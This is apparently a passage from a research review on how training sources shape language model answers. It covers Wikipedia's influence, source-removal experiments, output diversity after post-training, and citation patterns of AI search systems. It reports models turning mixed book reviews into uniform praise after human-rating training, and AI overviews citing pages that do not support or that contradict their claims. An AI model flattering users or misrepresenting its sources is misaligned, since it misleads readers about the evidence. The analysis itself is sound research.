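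That estimate uses the wrong baseline. It compares a leading model's corpus of 15 trillion tokens with the roughly 1 trillion assumed for the small model's pretraining, but the measured effects came from the short training afterwards, in which the advocates' text was half or all of the data. If each edit added 200 tokens, and we accept the assumptions of triple weight for Wikipedia and three passes, the edits would make up 225,000 of 15 trillion tokens, or about one in 67 million. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models trained with and without inserted texts, supports the concern about dilution, because models memorize a passage that appears once in a large corpus less strongly than one that appears once in a small corpus. Also, not all developers give Wikipedia extra weight; Olmo 3's did not.

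A better argument for a lasting effect is that few texts discuss a particular supermarket's egg policy, so Wikipedia could supply a large share of them in a corpus of any size, as it can for a minor river. But Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news reports and press releases reinforce the Wikipedia edits by repeating the same facts. If so, the model could have learned those facts without the edits. The experiments show that text like this can teach a model about animal welfare, but it is still unknown how much Wikipedia's version matters among trillions of other tokens.

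### Taking a source away

A direct way to test whether a model's answers depend on a source is to train the model twice, with and without that source. Researchers have done this for single facts, articles and whole websites, and the models trained without the source usually lost less than one might expect.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restarted two OLMo 2 models from early points in their training and reran the next stretch with altered data. For each fact the model had originally learned in that stretch, such as the capital of France, they replaced every document that mentioned both names, in this case France and Paris. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. The learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of all documents.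 Earlier training may also have contributed to the model's knowledge of these facts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) also found, in Persian, that deleting the sentences that pair the two names did not fully remove a fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net drop that combines larger losses and gains. The full model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The filtered model missed 261 of those but got roughly 160 others right that the full model had missed. They attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers. With less text about Warsaw, for example, the model no longer gives it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

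Removing a source from a model's training data has less effect if other sources contain the same information. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and compared it with one retrained without selected articles. The retrained model kept facts that appeared in several articles. It lost some facts that appeared only in a removed article but could still infer others. Ghosal and colleagues also designed a model in which each article activates its own small set of artificial neurons. Switching off a set had nearly the same effect as retraining without that article, so developers could eventually measure a source's contribution without the expense of retraining.

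*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) comes closest to testing Wikipedia as a whole. It compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile with others that were each trained without one kind of source.

| Source removed | Share of the corpus | Change on Wikipedia-based questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −2.7 | −0.6 |
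| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2 | −4.8 |

Removing Wikipedia from the training data hurt performance on Wikipedia-based questions less than removing legal texts did. It is hard to believe that the sources themselves explain this result. Because the researchers trained each model only once, it suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. They also trained every model further on the Natural Questions dataset before testing it. According to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), Wikipedia contains all the answers to those questions, so this step could have restored some of the information they had removed.

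Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison for news. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full FineWeb-Edu data, another without the sites that had opted out, and a third that also lacked 1,158 news publishers. The models averaged 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6%, respectively, on ten general tests, and scored 28.9%, 27.5% and 27.3% on 1,000 questions written from New York Times articles. The New York Times scores fell as expected, but the sampling error on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues think that republished articles and other sources made up for the missing publishers.

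A model can nevertheless learn nearly as many facts from Wikipedia alone as some models learn from the web. *LMEnt* (2025) describes models trained only on Wikipedia, using less than 5% as many tokens as comparable models. They answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions correctly, against 8.7% for Pythia-1.4B and 10.4% for OLMo-1B, and matched those models on questions about entities that often appear together. Wikipedia may therefore be nearly sufficient for such questions, but it may not be necessary, because so much of its content also appears elsewhere.

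None of these studies tested which version a model gives when sources disagree. If Wikipedia and its copies all name the Nile, a model trained without wikipedia.org would still answer "the Nile" and would score the same on every test above. So a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that a source has little influence over default answers. To measure that influence, researchers would have to remove the copies too, or give Wikipedia a version of the fact that no other site has.

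### Mistakes as tracers

A mistake peculiar to one source could help trace a model's answer, because a model that repeats the mistake must have got it from that source or from a copy. Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so that they could recognise copies in the same way. Wikipedia has many mistakes that might qualify, and it keeps a public record of when editors added and corrected each one. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of hoax articles from Wikipedia, could supply some, although it was intended for training software to detect hoaxes.

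No published study appears to use such mistakes to trace a model's answers. One difficulty is that models make mistakes of their own. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training would produce false statements even if the training data contained none. Chang and colleagues looked at 1,592 questions that their model got wrong. At least one of the ten most influential passages stated the model's answer for only 28.5% of these questions, and many of those answers turned out to be acceptable alternatives. Most of the other errors looked like guesses from partial information.

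A tracer therefore has to be a mistake that the model would be unlikely to guess, such as a wrong day of birth. Suppose researchers found 200 people whose birthdays were wrong on Wikipedia, and the wrong dates appeared nowhere else. A model that guessed at random among 365 days would match about 0.5 of them, so 20 matches would be strong evidence that the model had learned the dates from Wikipedia. Real guesses aren't evenly spread, and a model probably guesses 1 January too often. Researchers could allow for this by also counting matches with 200 other wrong dates that were equally plausible but never published.

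With an open corpus, researchers could also measure how much weight a model gives to Wikipedia. They would change several hundred obscure facts in the training copy of Wikipedia and, for each fact, add 1, 4, 20 or 100 ordinary web pages that give a different version. A second model would train on the same data with the two versions swapped, in case one is inherently more plausible. The researchers would then ask both models about each fact in many wordings and sample the answers repeatedly. If the models usually gave Wikipedia's version when 4 pages contradicted it, but the other version when 20 did, one Wikipedia article would be worth between 4 and 20 ordinary pages. Experiments on conflicting sources have not measured this weight, *w*. *Hubble* shows that such an experiment is feasible, since it trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, inserting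 texts into the training data of one model in each pair.

### Who can run these tests

| Method | What it requires | Olmo 3 | Llama 3.1 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The training corpus | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient attribution | The weights and the corpus | Yes | Only for texts the researcher supplies | No |
| Retraining without a source | The corpus, its order and the training procedure | Yes | No | No |
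| Tracer mistakes | Answers to questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nadkarni and colleagues could rerun parts of OLMo 2's training because the Allen Institute had published the data in its original order, copies of the model from many points in training, and the internal state of the training program at each point. Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its corpus, so Brazilek and colleagues could compute gradients but could rank only their own 72 sections. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini get neither the weights nor the data. The companies that own these models could run every test in the table, but outsiders would have to trust the results.

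Tracer mistakes are the exception, because they require only a list of mistakes and the ability to question the model. The researcher has to turn off web search, or the model may read the mistake on a page it retrieves. Even then, if the model repeats a mistake from Wikipedia, the researcher can't tell whether it came from Wikipedia or from a site that copied the mistake before it was corrected, unless they first checked old web archives for copies.

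## How much of the range of claims in the sources reaches the answers?

Outsiders can't trace a commercial model's answer to its sources, but they can compare the range of its answers with the range of what people have written on the same subject. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) defines generative monoculture as less variation in an attribute, such as whether a book review is positive, in a model's outputs than in the human texts it learned from, by a measure such as entropy. Because the definition applies to one attribute at a time, a model can be narrow in one attribute and not in another.

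### Mixed reviews become praise

Wu and colleagues took 742 books with ten reviews each from Goodreads, a book review website, and asked several models to review each book ten times. They had to assume that the models had trained on Goodreads reviews. A classifier then labelled every review positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose reviews were more than 95% positive. With at most ten reviews per book, that means every review was positive.

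| Reviewer | Training | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 | Pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna | Llama 2 plus example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 plus examples and human ratings | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | Pretraining and later training | 100% |

Requiring ten positive reviews out of ten makes the differences look larger than they are. If every book had the same proportion of positive reviews, the shares would imply about 70% positive for people, 75% for Llama 2, 92% for Vicuna and 98% for Llama 2 Chat. Even on this reading, later training removed nearly all the criticism, whereas the pretrained model had stayed fairly close to the human reviewers.

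Wu and colleagues suspect the human ratings are responsible. People tend to prefer positive text, which makes an assistant pleasant to talk to, but this preference can also carry over into its reviews of bad books. Simple remedies had limited success. When the researchers asked Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%. When they raised the temperature to 1.5, only about half of its reviews were coherent enough to use.

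The same narrowing appeared in programming. On 100 easy problems from a competition website, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were more than twice as accurate as the average human entrant, and their programs ran faster and used less memory. Their correct solutions were also much more alike than people's and drew on fewer algorithms. This is mostly good for a programmer who wants working code, but Wu and colleagues worry that companies using similar code may end up with the same security holes.

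### Small losses in pretraining

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested how much of the range of its training text a pretrained model reproduces. They used three families of small models with public training data. They gave a model the first three to five tokens of short passages from that data and compared the next two to four tokens it wrote with the originals.

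Most openings have too few recorded continuations to measure their range directly, so Wu and Farnia computed the entropy of the pairs of opening and continuation and subtracted the entropy of the openings alone. The difference is the variety that the continuations add. Their version of entropy treats similar texts as partly the same, and the exponential of the difference can be read as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

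For OLMo, this number was 339 in the training text. It fell to 297, a loss of 12%, when the model sampled from its unmodified probabilities, and to 219, a loss of 35%, when it always chose the most likely token. Pythia and GPT-Neo lost about 8% with ordinary sampling and just over 30% when they always chose the most likely token. The loss appeared in every setting, although it shrank to about 1.5% with ordinary sampling when the models saw 32 tokens and wrote 16.

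The results measure variety in short runs of tokens rather than in whole claims, and some of the missing variety may be typing errors and web clutter not worth keeping. Even so, the results fit the idea that pretraining roughly preserves the range of the sources, and that much more is lost when a program turns the model's probabilities into text.

### Where later training narrows the answers

Olmo 3 is useful for studying later training because its developers released a copy of the model from every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 of these copies, on 15 tasks. They measured how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning, and expressed each change in this diversity as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

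| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Pairs of better and worse answers | Rewards for correct answers | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of diversity came from training on example answers, before any training on preferences. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million examples. Instruct started from the copy of Think that had already lost 62%, but regained some diversity when its developers trained it on examples from a broader set of sources. Narrowing can therefore come from later training data dominated by a few sources, as well as from human preferences.

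RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but was much less reliable. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes by measuring diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all the answers and once among only the correct ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the second measure would not have fallen.

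On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained when only correct answers were counted, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. It can't be calculated for questions about values, which have no answer key. On those questions, Think lost 78% of its diversity.

Narrowing also makes repeated sampling less useful as a check. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's score on the school problems by 24 points but raised Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, this method made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

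### Several views in one answer

A more favourable explanation of why later training makes answers alike is that each answer covers more. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 contested questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, to versions of Llama 2. The pretrained model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, while the chat version's averaged 412 words and presented both sides much more often. The chat version's five answers to a question resembled one another, but each contained much of what the pretrained model had spread over several replies. Most of what the chat version left out was unhelpful.

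The study used small models from 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge, but it shows a weakness in any measure that compares whole answers. If a model always explains the case for the Nile and the case for the Amazon, its answers will look alike, even though every reader learns of both. For someone who asks only once, that model is better than one that names the Nile to 95 people and the Amazon to five.

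An answer that combines several views can still leave some out, as Peter and colleagues found when they examined which climate solutions later training promoted and which it removed. In eight families of open models, renewable energy became much more common, while changes to the economic system and social or political approaches became rarer. They describe renewable energy as nearly 45 times more likely to appear in a large, fully trained model than in a small pretrained one. That number is an odds ratio, so it would raise a 30% chance of a mention to about 95%, and it combines the effects of later training and model size.

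On poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more prominent and reform of landlords' practices became less so. Peter and colleagues argue that the climate results reflect public debate's existing bias towards technical fixes. But their prompts often asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in a single sentence, which leaves little room for the long, many-sided answers that Lake and colleagues observed.

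### Seventy million claims

Breaking answers into claims avoids some of these problems, because an answer that presents five views then counts as at least five claims. *What and Whose Knowledge?* reports the largest study of this kind, which covered 155 topics and 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. Each model received the same 200 requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about" democracy or the Berlin Wall, and answered each request twice, once from its weights and once with retrieved web text. This produced about 1.7 million responses.

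1. Llama 3.1 70B read each response three sentences at a time and listed the separate claims about the topic, 70 million in all.
2. A second program compared each claim with the six most similar claims before it. It put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other.
3. The researchers computed the Hill-Shannon diversity of the groups, which gives an effective number of distinct claims for each model and topic.

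Checking whether one claim implies another works better here than measuring how similar they are. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" contradicts the same sentence with "not" added, but the two have a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical.

The researchers also had to make samples of different completeness comparable. For *n* claims, of which *f*₁ groups appear once and *f*₂ groups appear twice, they estimated coverage as

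*V* = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂].

Coverage is the chance that the next claim belongs to a group already found. In a sample of 10,000 claims where 3,000 groups appear once and 1,000 appear twice, coverage is about 0.70. For each topic, the researchers discarded claims at random from the more complete samples until all the models had the same coverage.

For comparison, they put the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same process. The averages were as follows.

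| Source of claims | Effective number of claims | Share of the search figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, from its weights | 940 | 30% |
| Average model, with retrieval | 1,596 | 51% |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 | 84% |
| Top 40 search results | 3,110 | 100% |

Diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen, and it rose more than fivefold from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The researchers consider this evidence against the common view that models' answers are uniformly narrow and not improving. GPT-5 is now well over a year old, so its score is weak evidence of how far today's models trail a search in diversity.

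Larger models produced fewer effective claims than smaller ones of the same generation. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones produced about 219 more and large ones 186 fewer. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

### Retrieval and language

Retrieval widened the range of claims in the answers much more for some topics than for others. The gain was large for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China, but small for those about some other countries. It was larger where the search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across 12 countries and the general topics. A model can pass on only as wide a range of claims as the retrieved pages contain, and the researchers searched from the United States, which may have brought up fewer sources from elsewhere.

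The researchers also compared the models' unaided answers on topics from eight countries with the English and local-language versions of Wikipedia. For five countries, the answers contained a significantly wider range of claims from the English version than from the local one. For the other three, the difference was not significant. A person who asks in English about a Brazilian president is therefore more likely to get the English-language account of her than the Brazilian one.

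All the requests were in English, though, so the result doesn't show what a model would answer in Portuguese. The choice of topics also biases the comparison. Every topic needed an English Wikipedia article of reasonable quality, but the local article did not have to meet the same standard. A model's claims would be more likely to find a match in longer English articles, whatever the model had learned.

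### Does a higher score mean better answers?

The claim count includes false claims. A model that always gives the right year for a battle contributes one claim, whereas a model that invents 12 different years equally often contributes 12. This casts doubt on the result about size in particular, because small models generally make more factual errors than large ones. Some of their extra diversity may be error. The study didn't score accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of errors from that of memorisation.

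Errors are a less likely explanation for the improvement over time. GPT-5 is generally more accurate than GPT-4o, and retrieval, which should reduce made-up claims, also raised diversity. Part of GPT-5's lead may come from its longer, more detailed answers, since detail produces rare claims. But GPT-5 also stood out when the researchers compared whole answers by similarity, a method that showed little change over time in most other models.

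In the comparison with search, the models got 200 different requests per topic while Google got only the topic's name, and the search sample was usually less complete than the models' samples. Both differences lower the score for search, so the researchers treat search's lead over the models as a minimum.

Other features of the comparison favour search. The web pages had a median length of 2,132 tokens but a mean of 12,836, so the shorter half contains at most about 8% of the text. A few very long documents may account for much of the range. In a test of claims that the grouping program had left ungrouped, 13.8% belonged in an existing group. The program probably makes this mistake more often with pages by 40 different authors than with one model's uniform prose, which would inflate the figure for search.

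Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, and nobody reads 200 chatbot essays, so the study compares what a whole population could encounter by each route. That is the right comparison for worries about shared knowledge, but the order could easily be reversed for one person who opens two links or reads one answer.

The researchers chose 125 of the 155 topics by hand, and all 155 are well documented. The range could be far narrower on obscure subjects, for both models and search. Search results are also only a stand-in for the training data. The 84% in the table is a share of what Google's top results contain, and nobody has measured the equivalent share for GPT-5's training text.

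### When one answer is enough

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* uses questions with many right answers and counts only valid answers, to avoid rewarding mistakes. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but leading models gave Euclid's all ten times they were asked for one. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

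The 6% sounds worse than it is. If each answer names one person, 100 answers could cover at most a tenth of a list of 1,000. Most people asked for a famous physicist would also say Einstein, and a student who asks for a proof and gets Euclid's gets a good answer. The researchers say that a standard answer is often appropriate, and that narrowness matters more when someone is exploring a subject or when millions of people get the same few examples.

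Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that whether variety is useful depends on the question. They divide requests into eight types by what would count as a useful difference between two answers. For example, 196 has exactly nine divisors, but there are several good ways to work that out. When someone asks why Isaac Newton is famous, the facts should stay the same while the perspective can vary. Jain and colleagues found that much of the apparent conflict between diversity and quality may come from measuring both in the same way for every type of request. When they told a model which kind of difference to aim for, they could increase variety where it was useful without increasing it on questions with a single answer.

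One request can also call for both agreement and variety. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives the example of someone with severe chronic pain. Every answer should agree on safe doses and dangerous drug combinations, but should also offer a range of treatments, including some without drugs. Other questions have two correct answers because they are ambiguous. If someone asks who was US president in 2025, an answer that names only Joe Biden or only Donald Trump is accurate but incomplete, because each held the office that year.

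| Question | What should stay the same | What a narrow answer would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The answer, nine | Nothing, unless the reader wants other methods |
| Which river is the longest? | The measurements and how geographers made them | The case for the Amazon |
| Who was president of the United States in 2025? | The date of the handover | One of the two presidents |
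| How should governments respond to climate change? | The physical evidence | Policies that some experts and voters favour |

Matching the proportions of claims in the training text would be the wrong goal for all four questions. A model should never give the wrong number of divisors, even if 5% of web pages did. If 95% of pages named the Nile, it should still mention the Amazon, because there is a real dispute over which river is longer.

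Models can often supply valid alternatives that they leave out by default. In ten ordinary attempts, the models in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* named an average of 1.9 to 4 different people per prompt. All of them named more when the researchers requested several names at once or kept asking for another. Asking for more helps a student who wants a second proof, but someone who doesn't know that the Nile's status as the longest river is disputed has no reason to ask about another river.

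## Which sources do AI search systems cite?

AI search systems such as Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT with search display citations, so auditors can count the cited domains and reuse most of the methods used to audit search engines. But the counts cover only the sources a system displays, and many answers display no sources.

### Two rankings of the same news citations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* uses data from AI Search Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two AI search models and can choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets, and the figures below cover just those.

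| Provider | News outlets cited | Most cited outlet | Share of top 20 outlets | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | Reuters, 22.8% | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 881 | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | BBC, 3.2% | 28.5% | 0.77 |

OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations by both measures. Google's were more concentrated than Perplexity's by the share of citations going to the top 20 outlets, but less concentrated by Gini. Perplexity's Gini was higher because its models cited many outlets only once or twice, so the top-20 share is the better guide to dependence on a few outlets.

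The published shares also limit the possible values of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). For OpenAI, the squares of the top 20 shares sum to 0.080, and the remaining outlets, each with 0.4% or less, can add at most 0.0013. OpenAI's news citations are therefore about as concentrated as if they were split equally among 12 outlets. The equivalent number is between 80 and 150 for Google and between about 90 and 190 for Perplexity. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which of the two was more concentrated, but their HHIs differ far less from each other than from OpenAI's.

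OpenAI's concentration may be less worrying than it looks. The news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press supplied 35% of its models' news citations. A system that cites Reuters directly may rely on just as many original sources as one that cites 20 newspapers carrying the same Reuters story. OpenAI's models also gave 96.2% of their citations to outlets with high quality ratings, compared with 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's.

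Models from the same provider cited much the same outlets, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.99, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different providers. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two models cite outlets in identical proportions, and 0 means that they have none in common. In 1,534 comparisons, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news detectably affected which answer users chose.

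### The same question, different pages

In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and its Gemini 2.5 Flash model for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Of these, 5,000 were a representative sample of real searches, and the rest included debate questions, product comparisons and requests for explanations. All three products returned sources for 7,439 queries, with an average of about nine sources each.

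The average Jaccard similarity between the pages returned was 0.18 for Google's AI overviews and ordinary Google search, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 for the overviews and Gemini. With nine pages in each list, 0.18 means just under three pages in common and 0.11 means just under two. That is little agreement for three products from one company, but Google and Bing agreed even less. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, ordinary Google results scored 0.23 against the overviews and 0.14 against Bing.

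Some of the disagreement between the products is due to chance. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, the Jaccard similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. The products differed from one another much more than each did between its own two runs.

Other systems are less stable. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 Swiss-German consumer questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, up to ten times each. Two runs less than 24 hours apart had an average similarity of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject, and ChatGPT's average was 0.23. Runs on consecutive days were about as similar, so most of the variation probably came from randomness in the systems rather than changes to the web.

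Yet when Schulte and colleagues pooled citations over nearly two months, the Gini coefficient averaged 0.715. A system can cite different sources each time it answers and still cite a few of them far more often than the rest. Someone who asks only once can't tell which sources recur.

How auditors access a system also matters. Grossman and colleagues questioned Gemini through its API, the interface for programmers, which may not behave like the app. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's API cited the same sites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. Audits that use an API are therefore probably more reliable about sites than about pages.

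Systems from different companies overlap slightly more in the sites they cite. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten Chinese and English-language systems in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. On average, two systems shared about seven of their 20 most cited domains (a similarity score of 0.201). Google's AI search and xAI's Grok were an exception, sharing eight of their top ten. Most people who switch systems will therefore see different sources, as people who switched from Google to Bing did in 2022.

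### Which kinds of site gain and lose

Overviews and Gemini cited popular sites less than ordinary search did. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the sources in Google's ordinary results, 36.5% in overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. The gap was wider for the first source listed, which came from one of these sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions.

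Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters. All 21 block Google-Extended, a control that lets sites keep Gemini from using their pages. The block doesn't apply to overviews, but sites with the block also appeared less often in overviews than in ordinary search results. If careful publishers are more likely to block AI companies, their absence could lower the overall quality of the sources that AI systems cite.

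Evidence on the quality of cited sources is mixed. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries between March and April 2026 and obtained 7,583 overviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in the overviews had an average credibility of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the same results pages. But the top three links, which are as far as many people look, scored slightly higher than the overviews (0.753 to 0.736). In Grossman and colleagues' searches for politicians, 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search and 15.0% in Gemini.

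### Sites that belong to the search company

Google's overviews cited YouTube and google.com, both of which Google owns, for more queries than its ordinary search did. Gemini also cited YouTube more often, by a smaller margin. Semrush, a search-marketing firm, found a similar preference for Google's own domains in AI Mode in 2025. In health, BrightEdge's *ChatGPT's top five health sources are government and hospital* (2026) reports that YouTube was the top source for overviews in August 2026. The top source for ChatGPT was the US National Institutes of Health, which appeared for 43% of the firm's prompts. These figures are better evidence of who benefits from the traffic than of whose claims people read, because a citation to YouTube could lead to a hospital's video or an amateur's.

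Baidu, China's largest search engine, favours its own sites much more strongly. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English queries into Chinese and ran them on Baidu and Google from Milan in summer 2026. Baidu seldom produced overviews for English queries, so they compared three settings.

| Setting | Overviews | Sites cited | Share of top site | Gini |
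|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, in Chinese | 410 | 443 | 27.1% | 0.895 |
| Google, in Chinese | 487 | 2,843 | 6.6% | 0.500 |
| Google, in English | 484 | 2,677 | 5.5% | 0.462 |

The sites Baidu cited most included its own encyclopaedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service. Li and colleagues counted these as separate sources, so counting by owner would make Baidu look even more concentrated. The published shares must include repeated links to the same site within an overview, although Li and colleagues write that they counted each site at most once per overview. Baidu's top site had 27.1% of 6,154 citations, or about 1,670, which is four times the number of overviews. The repeated links probably exaggerate the contrast with Google somewhat.

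An AI system may cite its owner's sites often simply because they are popular, so Liu and colleagues compared the share of each system's citations that went to its owner's sites with the share those sites received on the other systems. The last column below shows their published shares divided by their published ratios.

| System | Owner | Share of citations to the owner's sites | Share of the same sites on other systems |
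|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 1.9% |
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 1.8% |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 2.3% |

These gaps are too large for popularity to explain, but they don't prove that the companies rank their own sites higher. Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, supplied 20% of Wenxin's citations and none of any other system's. Its absence from the other nine systems suggests that Baidu's rivals can't retrieve its pages, or choose not to. Each company may be favouring its own sites, losing access to its competitors' sites, or both. Either way, the sources users see depend on who owns the assistant.

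Chinese systems differ in how concentrated their citations are. The 20 most cited domains received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but 20.5% of DeepSeek's, the lowest share among the ten systems.

### ChatGPT's changing citations

All these figures can go out of date quickly. Semrush tracked more than 230,000 prompts each week from July to October 2025 and saw ChatGPT's citations to Reddit and Wikipedia fall sharply in mid-September, although they remained its two most cited sites. According to Search Engine Land, the number of sources ChatGPT drew on then rose by 80% in October, while its mentions of Reddit fell by 82%. A change like this could easily have altered the concentration of OpenAI's news citations, which was measured in spring 2025.

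*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in October 2026 that government health sites, research sites and regulators had risen in ChatGPT's American citation rankings, while sites that explain subjects to general readers had fallen. *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Semrush data in which ChatGPT cited news more than Gemini or Google's other AI tools did. The firms that supply such data sell services to companies that want AI systems to cite them, and they choose which prompts to track, so the direction of a large change is more believable than its exact size.

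If ChatGPT now cites a regulator where it used to cite an explainer, readers get closer to the original source. But a shift to official sources could also concentrate citations, since a country has many health websites and only a few health agencies.

Many answers have no citations. Southern also reports that ChatGPT did not search for most of its answers to logged-out users of the free version. In tests by Schulte and colleagues, only 42.2% of ChatGPT's runs returned a citation, partly because it tended not to search when asked for a definition. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, which compares six AI systems with Google and Bing, found no cited websites in 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's in 2025.

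Citation rates also vary by subject. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions*, describes a report in which ChatGPT cited sources far more often for travel than for education. Citation audits may therefore be least informative about the basic facts that students ask for, where a default answer from the model's weights can go unchallenged.

### What a citation proves

A page can influence an answer without being cited. Ahrefs, another search-marketing firm, analysed 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts and found that ChatGPT cited about half of the pages it retrieved. It probably never opened some of the others, so it doesn't necessarily read two pages for each one it cites. Searchable, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers, found that the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose overnight from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. The firm couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was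 reading more pages or only disclosing more of them. An auditor counting those pages could therefore have mistaken a change in disclosure for a wider range of sources.

The opposite problem is a citation to a page that doesn't support the answer. Xu and colleagues used a language model to break overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the text of the cited pages. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the point. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%, for a total of 11.0%. The program didn't read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the total would fall to about 5.3%.

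Other estimates are much worse. Grossman and colleagues cite earlier research in which 25% of citations in AI search didn't support the sentence they accompanied, and in the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, the cited page supported only 56.7% of statements. Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, even if the link beside the claim led to the wrong page. Their figure is more useful for judging whether an answer has a basis somewhere in its sources, but the stricter figures are closer to what readers find when they click.

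Citing more credible sources doesn't necessarily solve this. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the pages supported the claims, so a system can misreport a government agency as easily as a blog.

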